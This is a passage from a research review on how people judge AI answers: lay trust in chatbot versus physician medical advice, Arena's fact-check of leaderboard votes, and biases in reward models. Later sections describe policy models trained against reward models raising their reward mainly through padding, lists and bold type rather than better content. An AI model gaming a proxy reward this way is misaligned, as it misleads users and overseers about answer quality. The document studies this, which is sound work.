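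Following a chatbot's advice also doesn't show that someone prefers it to a person's. Participants in these experiments had only the chatbot's answer and whatever they could work out themselves, and they might have followed a confident stranger just as often. If a friend told the tenant that the limit was 21 days, she would have to choose between the friend's answer and the chatbot's, and her choice would show which she preferred.

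*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports experiments in which participants could decline to answer a question. They almost stopped declining once they could consult an AI. The same happened in a repeat with 310 people, for which the researchers had prepared wrong AI answers in advance. The effect persisted when participants gained ten cents for a correct answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and broke even by declining.

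### Comparisons with newer models

To settle whether people prefer wrong AI answers, an experiment would need to pair an AI answer that experts had judged wrong with a human answer they had judged right, then ask people which they preferred. Those people would have to be unable to check the answers easily. Searches of recent preprints found no study from 2025 or 2026 that did this with current models outside medicine, which the next section covers, though journals or conference proceedings may contain one. Much of the related research measures responses to AI errors without this comparison. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), for instance, sorts experiments on AI errors by whether they measured scepticism, verification or reliance, none of which requires a human answer.

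Recent studies that do compare human and AI work have reached different results, and none of them settles the matter:

- In *Can the current trends of AI handle a full course of mathematics?* (2025), readers compared answers to 16 real student questions. They favoured the human answer on 12 and the AI's on one. The human answers came from the researchers themselves, who were experienced teachers, and a count of preferences can't show whether readers were rejecting errors or a less helpful explanation.
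- *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026) found the opposite preference. Participants agreed with individual comments by a human and an AI about equally often, but 44% preferred the AI overall and 23% the human. The paper attributes the gap to style and structure rather than accuracy.
- Experts who judged human and AI labels for passages of text in *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026), without knowing the source, showed no clear preference between the human labels and those from GPT-5.5, a far newer model than the one the programmers saw. But they were experts, and the paper argues that even agreement among human labellers is not a reliable standard of correctness.

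The legal study could provide part of the missing evidence with fairly little extra work. Schneiders and colleagues have published all 18 cases, both sets of answers and the individual ratings, and they recommend that legal experts assess the advice. If independent lawyers graded the 36 answers, researchers could identify the cases where GPT-4o was wrong and the human lawyer was right, then check which advice people were more willing to act on. There may be only a handful of such cases.

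## Lay trust in chatbot and physician answers to medical questions

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues at MIT had experts grade a chatbot's medical answers, a step the legal study left out, and then asked members of the public what they thought of the answers. Their preprint is *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), and the medical journal NEJM AI published a later version, *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (2025). A heading in the preprint describes low-accuracy AI answers as "deemed more trustworthy" than doctors' answers. The low-accuracy answers did get a slightly higher average rating, but the difference was not statistically significant. An answer could also count as low accuracy without any physician calling it wrong.

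### The three experiments

The researchers took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where registered physicians answer patients, along with one physician's reply to each. GPT-3, on its default settings, wrote a second reply to each question. Four physicians from Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco then judged whether all the information in each AI answer was accurate. A "yes" earned three points, a "maybe" two and a "no" one. Answers with at least 10 of the possible 12 points (56%) counted as high accuracy, and the rest (44%) as low accuracy.

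The researchers chose 90 answers from this material: 30 written by doctors, 30 high-accuracy AI answers and 30 low-accuracy AI answers. They recruited 100 people online for each of the three experiments, and each person read ten questions with one answer apiece, picked at random from the 90.

In the first experiment, people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right 50% of the time for doctors' answers, 53% for high-accuracy AI answers and 50% for low-accuracy ones, which is about chance level. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5, whether they were right or wrong.

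In the second experiment, 96 people rated the answers without any information about the source.

| | Doctors | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would seek medical attention (1 to 5) | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

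The high-accuracy AI answers scored significantly better than the doctors' answers on the first three measures, but the low-accuracy answers did not on any. For trust, the reported p-values imply a margin of error of about a quarter of a point either way, so the real gap between the low-accuracy AI answers and the doctors' answers could be close to half a point or zero. People appear to have rated the low-accuracy answers about as highly as the doctors' answers.

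People also rated the high-accuracy AI answers above the low-accuracy ones on validity, trust and completeness, but none of those differences was significant either. Taken at face value, the shares of answers judged valid give a d′ of about 0.5, so people could probably tell the more accurate answers from the less accurate ones, but only weakly.

The abstract reports "a high tendency to follow the potentially harmful medical advice", which is stronger than the evidence supports. An average of 3.85 out of 5 is fairly high, but willingness to follow the advice didn't differ significantly between the three kinds of answer. The physicians had graded accuracy, completeness and how definite each answer was, but not harm. The survey also told people to imagine that they were asking their own doctor, so the 3.85 is little evidence of what they would do after reading the same text on a chatbot's website.

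### What "low accuracy" meant

The physicians' instructions defined "maybe" as information that is up for debate or depends heavily on the situation. An answer with three "maybe" grades and one "yes" scored nine points and went into the low-accuracy group, although nobody had called it inaccurate. Much medical advice depends on the situation, so a lay reader who trusts such an answer has not necessarily made a mistake.

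The physicians also knew that they were grading an AI. Shekar and colleagues checked whether this affected the scores, and it seems to have made a large difference. Three of the original four physicians graded the doctors' answers as well. Out of 9 points for accuracy, they gave the doctors' answers an average of 8.12 and the AI's answers 7.00. Six other physicians graded the same material without knowing who had written what, and they gave the doctors' answers an average of 8.24 and the AI's 8.11, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups scored the doctors' answers almost identically, so the first group seems to have been stricter only with the AI.

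If the blind graders were right, GPT-3's answers were on average about as accurate as the doctors', so it isn't alarming that the public rated them about the same. That average covers all 150 AI answers, though, and the 30 in the low-accuracy group were presumably worse than the rest. Some were surely wrong. But the people who provided the study's reference labels knew the source of the answers, so the bias the study was examining may have affected the labels too.

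The doctors' answers were also a weak comparison for the AI's. They were brief forum posts averaging 47 words, and some seem hastily written. One, on taping a football player's fingers, contains "too tight are be too sticky" and "iif you single tape a figure 8". Another repeats most of the patient's question before recommending a specialist. Participants in the second experiment rated their understanding of the doctors' answers at 3.97 out of 5, compared with 4.58 for the high-accuracy AI answers and 4.48 for the low-accuracy ones. Scores on a standard readability formula did not differ significantly, but such formulas are based on word and sentence length and don't detect garbled sentences.

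Clear writing is therefore a plausible explanation for the AI's good ratings. Length isn't, because the AI's answers were slightly shorter (44 words for high-accuracy answers and 40 for low-accuracy ones), and the differences were not significant. Length could be a factor with later chatbots, which write more. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a comparison of advice about medicines, the median chatbot answer had 186 words and the median physician's answer 77. Evaluators recognised the chatbot's answers almost every time, so people may also be better at identifying later chatbots' answers than participants in the MIT study, who guessed at about chance level.

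In one exchange, a patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The physician said no, explained that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, and described the treatment, a drainage tube between the ribs. GPT-3's answer was that the surgery might improve the condition but that this was "not guaranteed". This answer is easier to read than the physician's and sounds suitably careful, but a layperson could not tell from it that the surgery treats a different problem.

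### When people know the source

In the third experiment, Shekar and colleagues told each participant that all ten answers came from a doctor, from an AI, or from a doctor assisted by AI, regardless of their real source. The labels made little difference on most measures, including willingness to follow the advice, but they affected trust. Trust in high-accuracy AI answers averaged 4.55 when participants thought a doctor had written them and 4.10 under either of the other labels. For low-accuracy AI answers, the three averages were 4.09, 3.93 and 4.01, which did not differ significantly.

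When answers were correctly labelled, doctors' answers averaged 4.15 for trust and low-accuracy AI answers averaged 3.93, reversing the order from the second experiment. Only about 33 people saw each label and the researchers did not test this comparison, so it is only a hint. Still, the main result comes from people who, unlike most chatbot users, didn't know the source.

Larger experiments confirm that labeling medical advice as AI-written lowers trust in it. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) reports two studies in which 2,280 people read the same four exchanges, about giving up smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. ChatGPT had drafted the advice, and a physician had edited it and checked its accuracy. In the first study, people who thought a physician had written the advice rated it 0.28 standard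 deviations more reliable than people who thought an AI had. At that difference, a random person from the physician group would give a higher rating than a random person from the AI group about 58% of the time. Willingness to follow the advice, measured only in the second study, fell by slightly more. Advice labeled "human + AI" was rated no more reliable than advice labeled "AI".

The advice in those studies was sound, so the label made people more suspicious of good advice. In the MIT study, the label lowered trust in the accurate AI answers and had no clear effect on trust in the inaccurate ones. Together, these results suggest that AI labels, like general warnings, are a poor way to protect people from errors.

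The penalty also seems small compared with other influences. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, a preregistered survey experiment, found that people considered advice from a nurse more credible than advice from an AI, but that it mattered more whether the advice was intuitive. People were most reluctant to believe counterintuitive advice when the risks were high, yet accurate advice that surprises patients may be what they most need to hear. When Reis and colleagues offered people a link to the service that had supposedly produced the advice, similar shares saved it in the AI group (18.5%) and the physician group (19.3%), so people may use a chatbot even if they say they trust it less.

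In 2023, Ayers and colleagues reported in JAMA Internal Medicine that blinded raters judged ChatGPT's replies to patients on a public forum to be of higher quality and more empathetic than physicians' replies. The raters were clinicians, as Reis and colleagues note, so the study did not test whether patients are easily impressed. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* repeated the comparison with a large sample of online participants, who also preferred the chatbot's replies and trusted them more. The chatbot's replies offered more validation, more praise for seeking help and more medical information, and they seemed less hurried. People gave the highest empathy ratings to chatbot replies they believed a physician had written.

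### Decisions after a conversation

Ratings of a finished answer leave out the conversation that produces it. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford tested the whole process in a randomised trial, published in Nature Medicine in February 2026. According to the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026), participants received a detailed scenario written by doctors, such as a young man with a sudden severe headache after a night out. They had to say what might be wrong and what to do next, for example see a GP or go to hospital. Some used a chatbot, while the control group used whatever they normally would, which for most people meant searching the web.

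The trial had 1,298 participants in Britain, ten scenarios and three models: GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R. Newsmax's *Study* (2026), a Reuters report, gives the main results. When the researchers gave the models the scenarios directly, the models identified the condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%, which was no better than the control group.

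In diagnosis, people using the models scored at least 60 percentage points lower than the models did alone. In choosing a course of action, the gap was only about 12 points, because the models themselves weren't very good at it. Even someone who typed in the whole scenario and followed the chatbot's advice exactly would have chosen wrongly more than four times in ten.

Misplaced trust accounts for only part of this. CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, a reprint of a New York Times report, attributes about half of the mistakes to what users typed. One person mentioned severe stomach pains lasting an hour but left out their location and frequency, which would have pointed to gallstones, and the chatbot suggested indigestion. In other conversations the user did nothing obviously wrong. Two people described the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, but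 the chatbot told the one who wrote "worst headache ever" to go to hospital and the one who wrote of a "terrible" headache to lie down in a dark room.

The second patient got a wrong answer and couldn't tell that from reading it. In the Oxford trial, chatbots also often mixed good and bad recommendations, and users struggled to tell them apart. But a wrong final decision could mean that someone believed bad advice, ignored good advice or never got good advice, and the totals don't separate these cases. The trial is therefore strong evidence that access to a knowledgeable chatbot doesn't guarantee better decisions, but much weaker evidence that people are too trusting.

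The participants were also acting out somebody else's illness, and a person with a real headache might have described it better. OpenAI told the New York Times that it had retired the model used in the trial and that its current models are about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question. More follow-up questions could prevent some of the failures, since a doctor would have asked about the stomach pains too. But the sixfold figure comes from OpenAI's own data, and only another trial with real users would show whether the questions improve their decisions.

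### Ratings and accuracy in newer studies

Two newer studies measured trust in answers whose accuracy the researchers knew, and their results differ on how much people notice inaccuracy. In *But it sounded confident*, a study of medical advice from chatbots, participants rated their trust in inaccurate advice much lower than in accurate advice, by about two points. Neither age nor self-rated health literacy had a significant effect.

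*When Should I Trust This?* (2026) tested labels that show how confident a chatbot is or where its information comes from, using questions about medicine, mathematics and gardening. Before participants learned which answers were correct, they trusted the correct ones more, but by only 0.084 standard deviations. This means a randomly chosen rating of a correct answer would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of an incorrect one about 52% of the time. After participants learned which answers were correct, correctness had the largest effect on their opinions, so they cared about accuracy but could barely detect it on their own. They also rated the medical answers as less accurate than those on the other two topics, which suggests a general caution about medicine.

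The results most likely differ because some errors are much easier to spot than others. Many people will recognize that putting butter on a burn is bad advice, but not many will notice a plausible but incorrect dose. The errors in the MIT study are among the harder ones to spot because many of its answers are debatable. If this explanation is right, no single figure can describe how well the public detects medical errors, and a researcher can get a reassuring or an alarming figure by choosing which errors to test.

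Neither study compared a wrong chatbot answer with a correct one from a physician. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes an older test in which experts and non-experts judged 94 answers from ChatGPT-4. Both groups called an answer correct in 31% of cases, and they agreed only 34% of the time. With so little agreement, at least one group judged these answers poorly, but the agreement rate can't show whether the non-experts were too generous or too harsh.

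### When trusting the chatbot is reasonable

A patient at home who doesn't trust a chatbot has to trust something else, perhaps a web search, a relative or a stranger on a forum, and current chatbots compare well with some of these. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, assessors compared answers to health questions from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with answers to the same kind of questions from Reddit users tagged as physicians. The physicians' answers got significantly more negative ratings in every area except references. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a systematic review, found that evaluators often judged AI answers more complete and helpful than physicians'. The studies it covered generally found no major harmful errors, but they did find occasional inaccuracies.

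Suppose a chatbot is right on 90 of a patient's 100 questions and her next best source is right half the time. If she believes everything the chatbot tells her, she gets 90 right answers. If she instead tries to be critical, she might reject four of the ten wrong answers but also 18 of the 90 right ones. She then takes those 22 questions to her other source, gets 11 right, and finishes with 83. She ends up with seven fewer right answers, even though she rejected wrong answers at twice the rate of right ones. Rejecting answers helps only when the rejected answers are right less often than their replacements. For someone who is bad at spotting errors and has poor alternatives, believing the chatbot can be sensible, and the high trust ratings in these experiments would then be no cause for alarm.

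But that depends on the alternatives, and forum posts are a weak one. Physicians outperformed ChatGPT in the comparison of advice about medicines. The 90% must also hold for questions as patients type them, and the Oxford trial shows that accuracy on these can fall far below a model's score on a complete description. Published tests also disagree about how accurate chatbots are. *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* (Houston, 2026) reports a test in which a fifth of the answers from five popular chatbots were "highly problematic".

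Counting answers also treats every mistake as equally bad. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* put patients' questions about breathing problems to three models, including GPT-5.5, and graded the answers blind. Many were accurate and safe, and GPT-5.5 did best. But all three models sometimes missed warning signs or underestimated how urgently a patient needed care, particularly in acute and high-risk cases. A patient could reasonably trust such a model's explanation of what causes asthma and still call a doctor about breathlessness that the model rates as not urgent.

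## How closely votes track factual accuracy in everyday use

The experiments described so far used questions that researchers had chosen, but factual accuracy matters for only some of what ordinary users ask. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) includes a fact-check of 50 real conversations, most of which were about recommendations, feelings or opinions. Twelve answers made factual claims, and nine of those contained at least one error. In two cases the user picked the option with the most mistakes. Another user, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing the model until it made something up. The sample is too small to show how often people vote for the less accurate answer.

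### Arena's audit

Arena, the company behind the leaderboard once called Chatbot Arena, has far more data. Its list of posts dates its audit, *Factuality in the Arena*, to 14 July 2026. Arena took a random sample of "battles", the comparisons that visitors vote on, and extracted the individual claims from both answers. It kept only objective, unambiguous claims that could be checked on the web, such as "The current president of the US is 82 years old" but not "The current president is doing a good job".

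AI agents then searched the web and gave each claim a probability of being true. Arena calibrated these probabilities against claims with verified labels. An agent could check a claim like the tenant's 30-day limit, which should get a low probability.

The audit covered more than 2 million claims from about 130,000 battles in Text Arena, the general leaderboard, and 40,000 in Search Arena, where the models can search the web. The agents judged 87% of the text claims and 89% of the search claims to be true. A text answer contained about five claims on average. If each claim had an independent 13% chance of being false, about half of all five-claim answers would contain at least one false claim. The real share is probably lower, because errors tend to cluster in the same answers. Claims about law and government were the least accurate, though accuracy differed only slightly between fields.

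Arena also compared the models' accuracy scores with their scores from votes. It reports "a weak positive correlation", without giving a coefficient in the text, and calls the two signals "largely orthogonal", meaning that one score is little help in predicting the other. Most of the models that voters liked best lost points as Arena gave more weight to accuracy. This is not very surprising, since models picked for a high score on one measure usually look less exceptional on any other measure only loosely related to it.

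More worryingly, vote scores have climbed over time for nearly every developer, but Arena found that only OpenAI had steadily improved its accuracy as well. The accuracy of Google's and Anthropic's models stayed about the same over the past year. So approval can rise while accuracy doesn't, as the argument at the start of this reference predicts. But the audit doesn't show that voters were rewarding polish, because the newer models may also write better code or follow instructions more closely, which a count of true claims wouldn't measure.

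### How the combined ranking works

Arena used the audit to build a second leaderboard that counts both votes and accuracy. For each battle, it averages the probabilities of the claims in each answer and turns the difference into a result between 0 and 1:

accuracy result for A = 1/(1 + exp(−(average for A − average for B)/T))

This is the same S-shaped curve that reward models use. T sets how much a small difference in accuracy counts, and Arena chose it so that the accuracy results vary as much as the votes do. Most votes are outright wins or losses, so a fairly small difference must produce a fairly decisive result. Arena then fits one set of Bradley–Terry scores to both the votes and the accuracy results, with a default weight of 25% on accuracy.

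Suppose voters prefer model A to model B in 60% of battles, and that A's claims average 0.85 and B's 0.90 in every battle. If T is 0.05 (an invented value), A's accuracy result is 1/(1 + exp(1)), or about 0.27. With only these two models, the combined score gives A a winning chance of

0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.27 ≈ 0.52

On the usual Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning, A's lead shrinks from about 70 points to about 12. If A had won less than about 58% of the votes, it would have fallen behind B.

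An answer with no checkable claims never loses on accuracy. It ties if the other answer's claims are true on the whole and wins if they are false on the whole. If neither answer makes a checkable claim, only the vote counts. A model could therefore avoid losing on accuracy by giving evasive answers, but it would lose votes, which make up 75% of the ranking.

Visitors have to turn on the new ranking themselves. Arena explains in *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) that it didn't set the weight higher because its fact-checking is "very pedantic" and a helpful answer that is 90% true is usually worth more than a nearly empty one that is 100% true. The site's older correction, style control, adjusts for features such as length and formatting but doesn't check facts.

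### What the weak correlation means

AI fact-checkers make mistakes. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) examined factual test questions whose makers kept a label only when two language models agreed on it. Of 20 labels that a statistical method flagged as suspicious, about half were wrong. Because the method was designed to find bad labels, this isn't a general error rate, but it shows that two models can agree and both be wrong. Searching the web doesn't always help. The check of 50 conversations found false statistics that even reputable sources such as Encyclopaedia Britannica sometimes repeat.

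Random mistakes of this kind would mostly cancel out over the thousands of claims behind a model's score, unlike mistakes that favour one company's models. In September 2026 Arena itself reported that AI judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do. That finding concerns preferences, and an agent that has to find evidence may be less biased, but it is a reason to be cautious about small differences between companies.

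Arena's method also gives every claim in an answer the same weight. Suppose two answers to the tenant each make five claims, and an agent gives true claims a probability of 0.95 and false ones 0.05. An answer that gets the deadline wrong and four background facts right would average 0.77. One that gets the deadline right but two background facts wrong would average 0.59. The first would get the higher accuracy score, although only the second would help her. Voters who preferred the second would be right, but their votes would weaken the correlation between votes and accuracy scores.

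*Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) measured something closer to usefulness by scoring answers on "nuggets", the individual facts that a good answer should cover. These scores had a significant, though not necessarily strong, correlation with votes on the same site. The two results are compatible if voters notice important omissions more easily than false statements. A long answer with ten facts, two of them wrong, would then beat a short one with four correct facts.

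The correlation between accuracy and votes can also differ greatly depending on whether it is measured across models or across individual answers. Suppose two models are each right on 90% of questions and make their mistakes independently, but one writes better. When only one answer is right, voters choose it 80% of the time. When both are right or both are wrong, they choose the better-written answer 70% of the time. The better writer wins about 66% of the votes even though the models are equally accurate, because only 18% of the pairs contain exactly one right answer. These voters are fairly good at rejecting errors, but someone reading the leaderboard couldn't tell. Conversely, if newer models are both more accurate and better written, accuracy and votes will rise together even if no voter ever notices a mistake.

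Finally, the models may be too similar in accuracy for a correlation to show up. Suppose the correlation between accuracy and votes is 0.6 across all models. Among a group whose accuracy varies only a third as much, the standard formula for range restriction gives about 0.24, even though voters care about accuracy just as much. The lower figure applies to someone choosing between the leading models, so she could learn little from their ranking by votes about which of them makes fewer false claims.

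Arena has a commercial interest in the audit's findings. It announced in June 2026 that its annualised revenue had reached $100 million, and it sells evaluations to some of the companies it ranks. Roof and Drew, in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*, name OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft as customers. The audit doesn't obviously favour customers, since most of OpenAI's models gained from it while Google's lost points or stayed level. Admitting that votes miss errors is also slightly awkward for a company built on votes, though Arena can offer its new ranking as a remedy. An outside group could settle most of these doubts by checking a sample of the same claims by hand.

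### Useful-looking search answers in 2023

An earlier audit, *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023), tested four search engines that write their own answers and cite web pages. Paid raters first judged how helpful and informative an answer seemed, then checked its citations. On average, citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they accompanied.

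| | Perceived usefulness (1 to 5) | Citations that support their sentence | Sentences with full support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 4.34 | 89.5% | 58.7% |
| NeevaAI | 4.48 | 72.0% | 67.6% |
| Perplexity | 4.56 | 72.7% | 68.7% |
| YouChat | 4.62 | 63.6% | 11.1% |

The correlation between the first two columns is −0.96, so the engines that seemed more useful had less reliable citations. But this is based on only four engines, whose usefulness ratings differ by less than 0.3 points. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from almost −1 to just above zero. Like Arena's result, the correlation also compares whole systems, so it can't show that raters preferred the individual answers with bad citations.

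Liu and colleagues suggest this happened because some engines copied more from the pages they cited. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied passages about biological evolution. The citations supported the passages, but the passages didn't answer the question, so raters had good reason to mark the answer down. The researchers also point out that they weren't measuring truth, since a true sentence can have the wrong citation and a well-cited sentence can repeat a web page's mistake. Later evidence from votes is more direct. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan et al. (2026) found that the number of citations influences votes even when the cited pages don't support the claims.

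### Mathematics and code

If votes miss errors because voters can't check the answers, votes should follow accuracy more closely on questions that voters can check. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) picked out 2,773 mathematical prompts with a definite answer from Arena votes from April to July 2025. Two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, marked the responses, and the researchers analysed only the 2,143 prompts (77%) on which the models agreed.

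In 23% of these cases, one response was right and the other wrong, and users picked the right one 74% of the time, clearly better than chance. The remaining 26% may include some ties. The prompts that the researchers dropped were probably harder than average, and voters might have done worse on those. The mistakes often involved discount rates, taxes or square roots, so people evidently don't always check answers even when they could do so with a calculator.

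Even in mathematics, most votes did not depend on which answer was right, because both responses were correct in 67% of cases. Users still picked a winner in 56% of those cases. Votes between two right answers outnumbered votes between a right and a wrong one by at least 1.6 to 1. The same dataset includes more than 1,000 prompts that are only greetings, such as "hi there", and users chose a winner for 79% of them. Votes like these affect a model's rank as much as any others.

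Jung and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.71 between correctness and preference in mathematics, which sounds much stronger than Arena's "weak" one. They don't state whether the correlation compares models or individual answers, and they didn't run the same test on subjects such as law or history. Their results suggest, but don't prove, that votes are more reliable where users can check the answers.

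For code, Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *BigCodeArena*, built a voting site that runs both programs and lets users try them before choosing, because people often misjudge code they have only read. The researchers collected about 4,700 votes and asked language models to predict them. Most models predicted the votes substantially better when they were given the results of running the code, such as screenshots, which suggests that users were judging what the programs did and not only how the code looked. But the votes record preferences, not whether a program passed a set of tests. A user comparing two working web pages may well choose the better-looking one without checking whether either loses her data when she closes the browser.

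## Length, formatting and citations as stand-ins for quality

A *surface cue* is a feature that can change while accuracy stays the same. Someone who votes for the better-looking of two web pages is responding to a surface cue. Length is another, because a writer can pad a wrong answer as easily as a right one. So are bullet points, bold type, emojis and the number of citations.

Discussions of surface cues often fail to separate three claims: people favour answers with the cue, reward models learn to score those answers higher, and training against such a reward model exaggerates the cue until the finished model uses it more than people wanted. One of these effects can be weak or absent even when another is strong. For example, people might like lists only a little while a reward model scores nearly every list highly.

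### Processing fluency

*Processing fluency* is psychologists' term for how easily people take in information. In experiments, people are somewhat more likely to judge a statement true if they have seen it before or if it appears in easy-to-read print, although neither affects whether it is true. The usual explanation is that people treat ease as a sign of truth. This is often a reasonable shortcut, since people who understand a subject tend to explain it more clearly.

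Most of these experiments use single short statements, so they are only suggestive about how people judge a page of advice. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had evaluators score chatbot answers in three rounds. The evaluators often confused correctness with relevance or consistency, and relied more on surface cues as the tasks became denser. But the scoring forms also changed between rounds, so the study can't isolate the effect of fluency.

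Fluency explains the appeal of headings and lists better than the appeal of length, because headings and lists make an answer easier to take in and extra length makes it more work. People may like long answers for a different reason, perhaps because they take length as a sign of effort or thoroughness.

### Length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how often the preferred answer in a pair was the longer one. This was true 55.7% of the time on WebGPT, a set of human comparisons of answers to general questions, 59.6% on technical answers from Stack Exchange, ranked by users' upvotes, and 63.1% on a set of conversations with automatically generated preferences. Random guessing would pick the preferred answer 50% of the time, so the people who compared the WebGPT answers had only a mild preference for length.

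The reward model the researchers trained on the WebGPT data relied on length much more heavily. Among answers to the same question, its scores correlated with length at 0.72. Yet it predicted people's choices only 61.5% of the time, about six percentage points better than always picking the longer answer.

Singhal and colleagues then used their reward models to train language models with seven billion parameters. To see how much of the gain in reward came from length, they grouped answers by length in 20-token ranges (a token is a word or part of one) and compared scores before and after training within each group. Since answers in a group are about equally long, any improvement there must come from something other than length.

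| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | Generated conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before training, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| The same share with a stronger brake on drift | 15.1% | 56.5% | 19.1% |

The 2% estimate is shaky because training lengthened the WebGPT answers so much that few groups contained answers from both before and after. Restraining the training more strongly gave more overlap and a share of 15%, so length still accounted for most of the gain. On Stack Exchange, the answers were already close to the length limit before training, so there was less to gain by lengthening them.

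Next, the researchers dropped the reward model and rewarded answers only for being close to a target length. On the WebGPT dataset, language models acting as judges preferred the resulting model's answers to the original model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for a model trained with the real reward model. Results on the other two datasets were similarly close.

Another test suggests that the judges were responding to more than length. The researchers took eight answers from the original model and kept the longest. These averaged 141 tokens, compared with 118 for the model trained on length alone, but the judges preferred them to ordinary answers only 48% of the time. Training for length must therefore have changed something else. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the brake discouraged repetitive padding and pushed the model towards more descriptive answers. Their results show that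 reward rose mostly through length, but they didn't check whether the answers became more or less accurate.

Developers have since tried to train the preference for length out of reward models, and some have overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including one at the top of a public leaderboard, on school mathematics problems. Each problem came with a wrong answer (184 words on average), a concise correct answer (171) and a wordy correct answer (477). A reward model without a length bias would choose the correct answer over the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer was concise or wordy.

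The oldest of the five models did no better than chance when the correct answer was concise, but usually chose the correct answer when that answer was wordy. It seems to have responded to length rather than to the mathematics. Several newer models had the opposite problem and chose the correct answer less often when it was wordy and the wrong answer was short. Their developers had trained them on data selected to remove the preference for longer answers.

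Fein and colleagues also tried a repair that needs no retraining. They averaged the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while reading) over wordy answers and subtracted the average for concise ones. The result is a direction that roughly represents wordiness, and they removed it from the activations before the model produced its score. When the repaired models picked the best of 64 answers to each problem in a new mathematics set, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. The gain is small, probably because the scores were only weakly related to length before the repair. The correlation between score and length among answers to the same question averaged only 0.076, far below the 0.72 from 2023, although the two figures come from different questions.

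### Lists, bold type and emojis

In about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, the winning answers averaged 192 words and the losing ones 160. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, found that winning answers also contained more bold type, lists and exclamation marks. When GPT-4 was the judge, most of these differences were larger, and it also favoured emojis and links, which people didn't. The votes alone can't show that people liked bold type for its own sake, because better models may use more of it.

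The researchers took answers with a given formatting feature and removed only that feature, making 200 pairs for each feature. GPT-4 preferred the version with bold type 89.5% of the time and the version with emojis about 87% of the time. But only models judged these pairs, so the results don't show which versions people would have chosen.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, showed similar pairs of answers to both people and models. They had GPT-4o rewrite answers to exaggerate one of five features: length, list structure, jargon, agreement with the user, or vagueness. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. On average, the features correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's scores. The choices of reward models and people differed least on structure, which both tended to favor.

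The slightly negative figure for people and the Arena votes measure different things, so they need not conflict. A longer answer on Arena often has more content, while a rewritten answer has roughly the same content in more words. People may mostly like what tends to come with length, in which case a reward model that learns to score length itself will reward padding that people would have rejected. This is a guess, because the average covers five quite different features, with only 100 pairs for each.

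The data used to train the reward models may explain part of the gap. In a sample of that data, annotators chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one of the two answers had one. Even a small imbalance can have a large effect. Zhang and colleagues removed every example containing lists from a dataset, and a reward model trained on the remaining data chose the version with a list 51% of the time. They then added pairs in which the answer with a list won, equal to 0.7% of the data, or about 500 pairs at most. A reward model trained on the new data chose lists 77.5% of the time. The same proportion of pairs favouring bold type raised the figure for bold from 57.5% to 88%.

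Zhang and colleagues then used these reward models to train a language model with direct preference optimisation, another method of training on comparisons. The trained models used bold type and lists more than the original did. This happened even with the reward model trained without the added pairs, perhaps because it still scored bold text slightly higher. They explain the increase by saying that a model can change its formatting more easily than it can improve its content.

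Repairing one bias can make another worse. One reward model preferred bold type 95.5% of the time and lists 68.5% of the time. After researchers retrained it to remove several known biases, its preference for bold fell to 77.5%, but its preference for lists rose to 84%. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) still treats length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold type as biases to correct.

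Some stylistic cues are harder to count than asterisks. Fein and colleagues measured how typical each answer was of a particular language model's writing, compared with other models'. In all five reward models, this typicality correlated weakly with the score, averaging about 0.1 in absolute value and reaching 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. Reward models may therefore favour one model's familiar style over another's, and there is no obvious feature to remove to correct this.

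### Factual errors against short or clumsy answers

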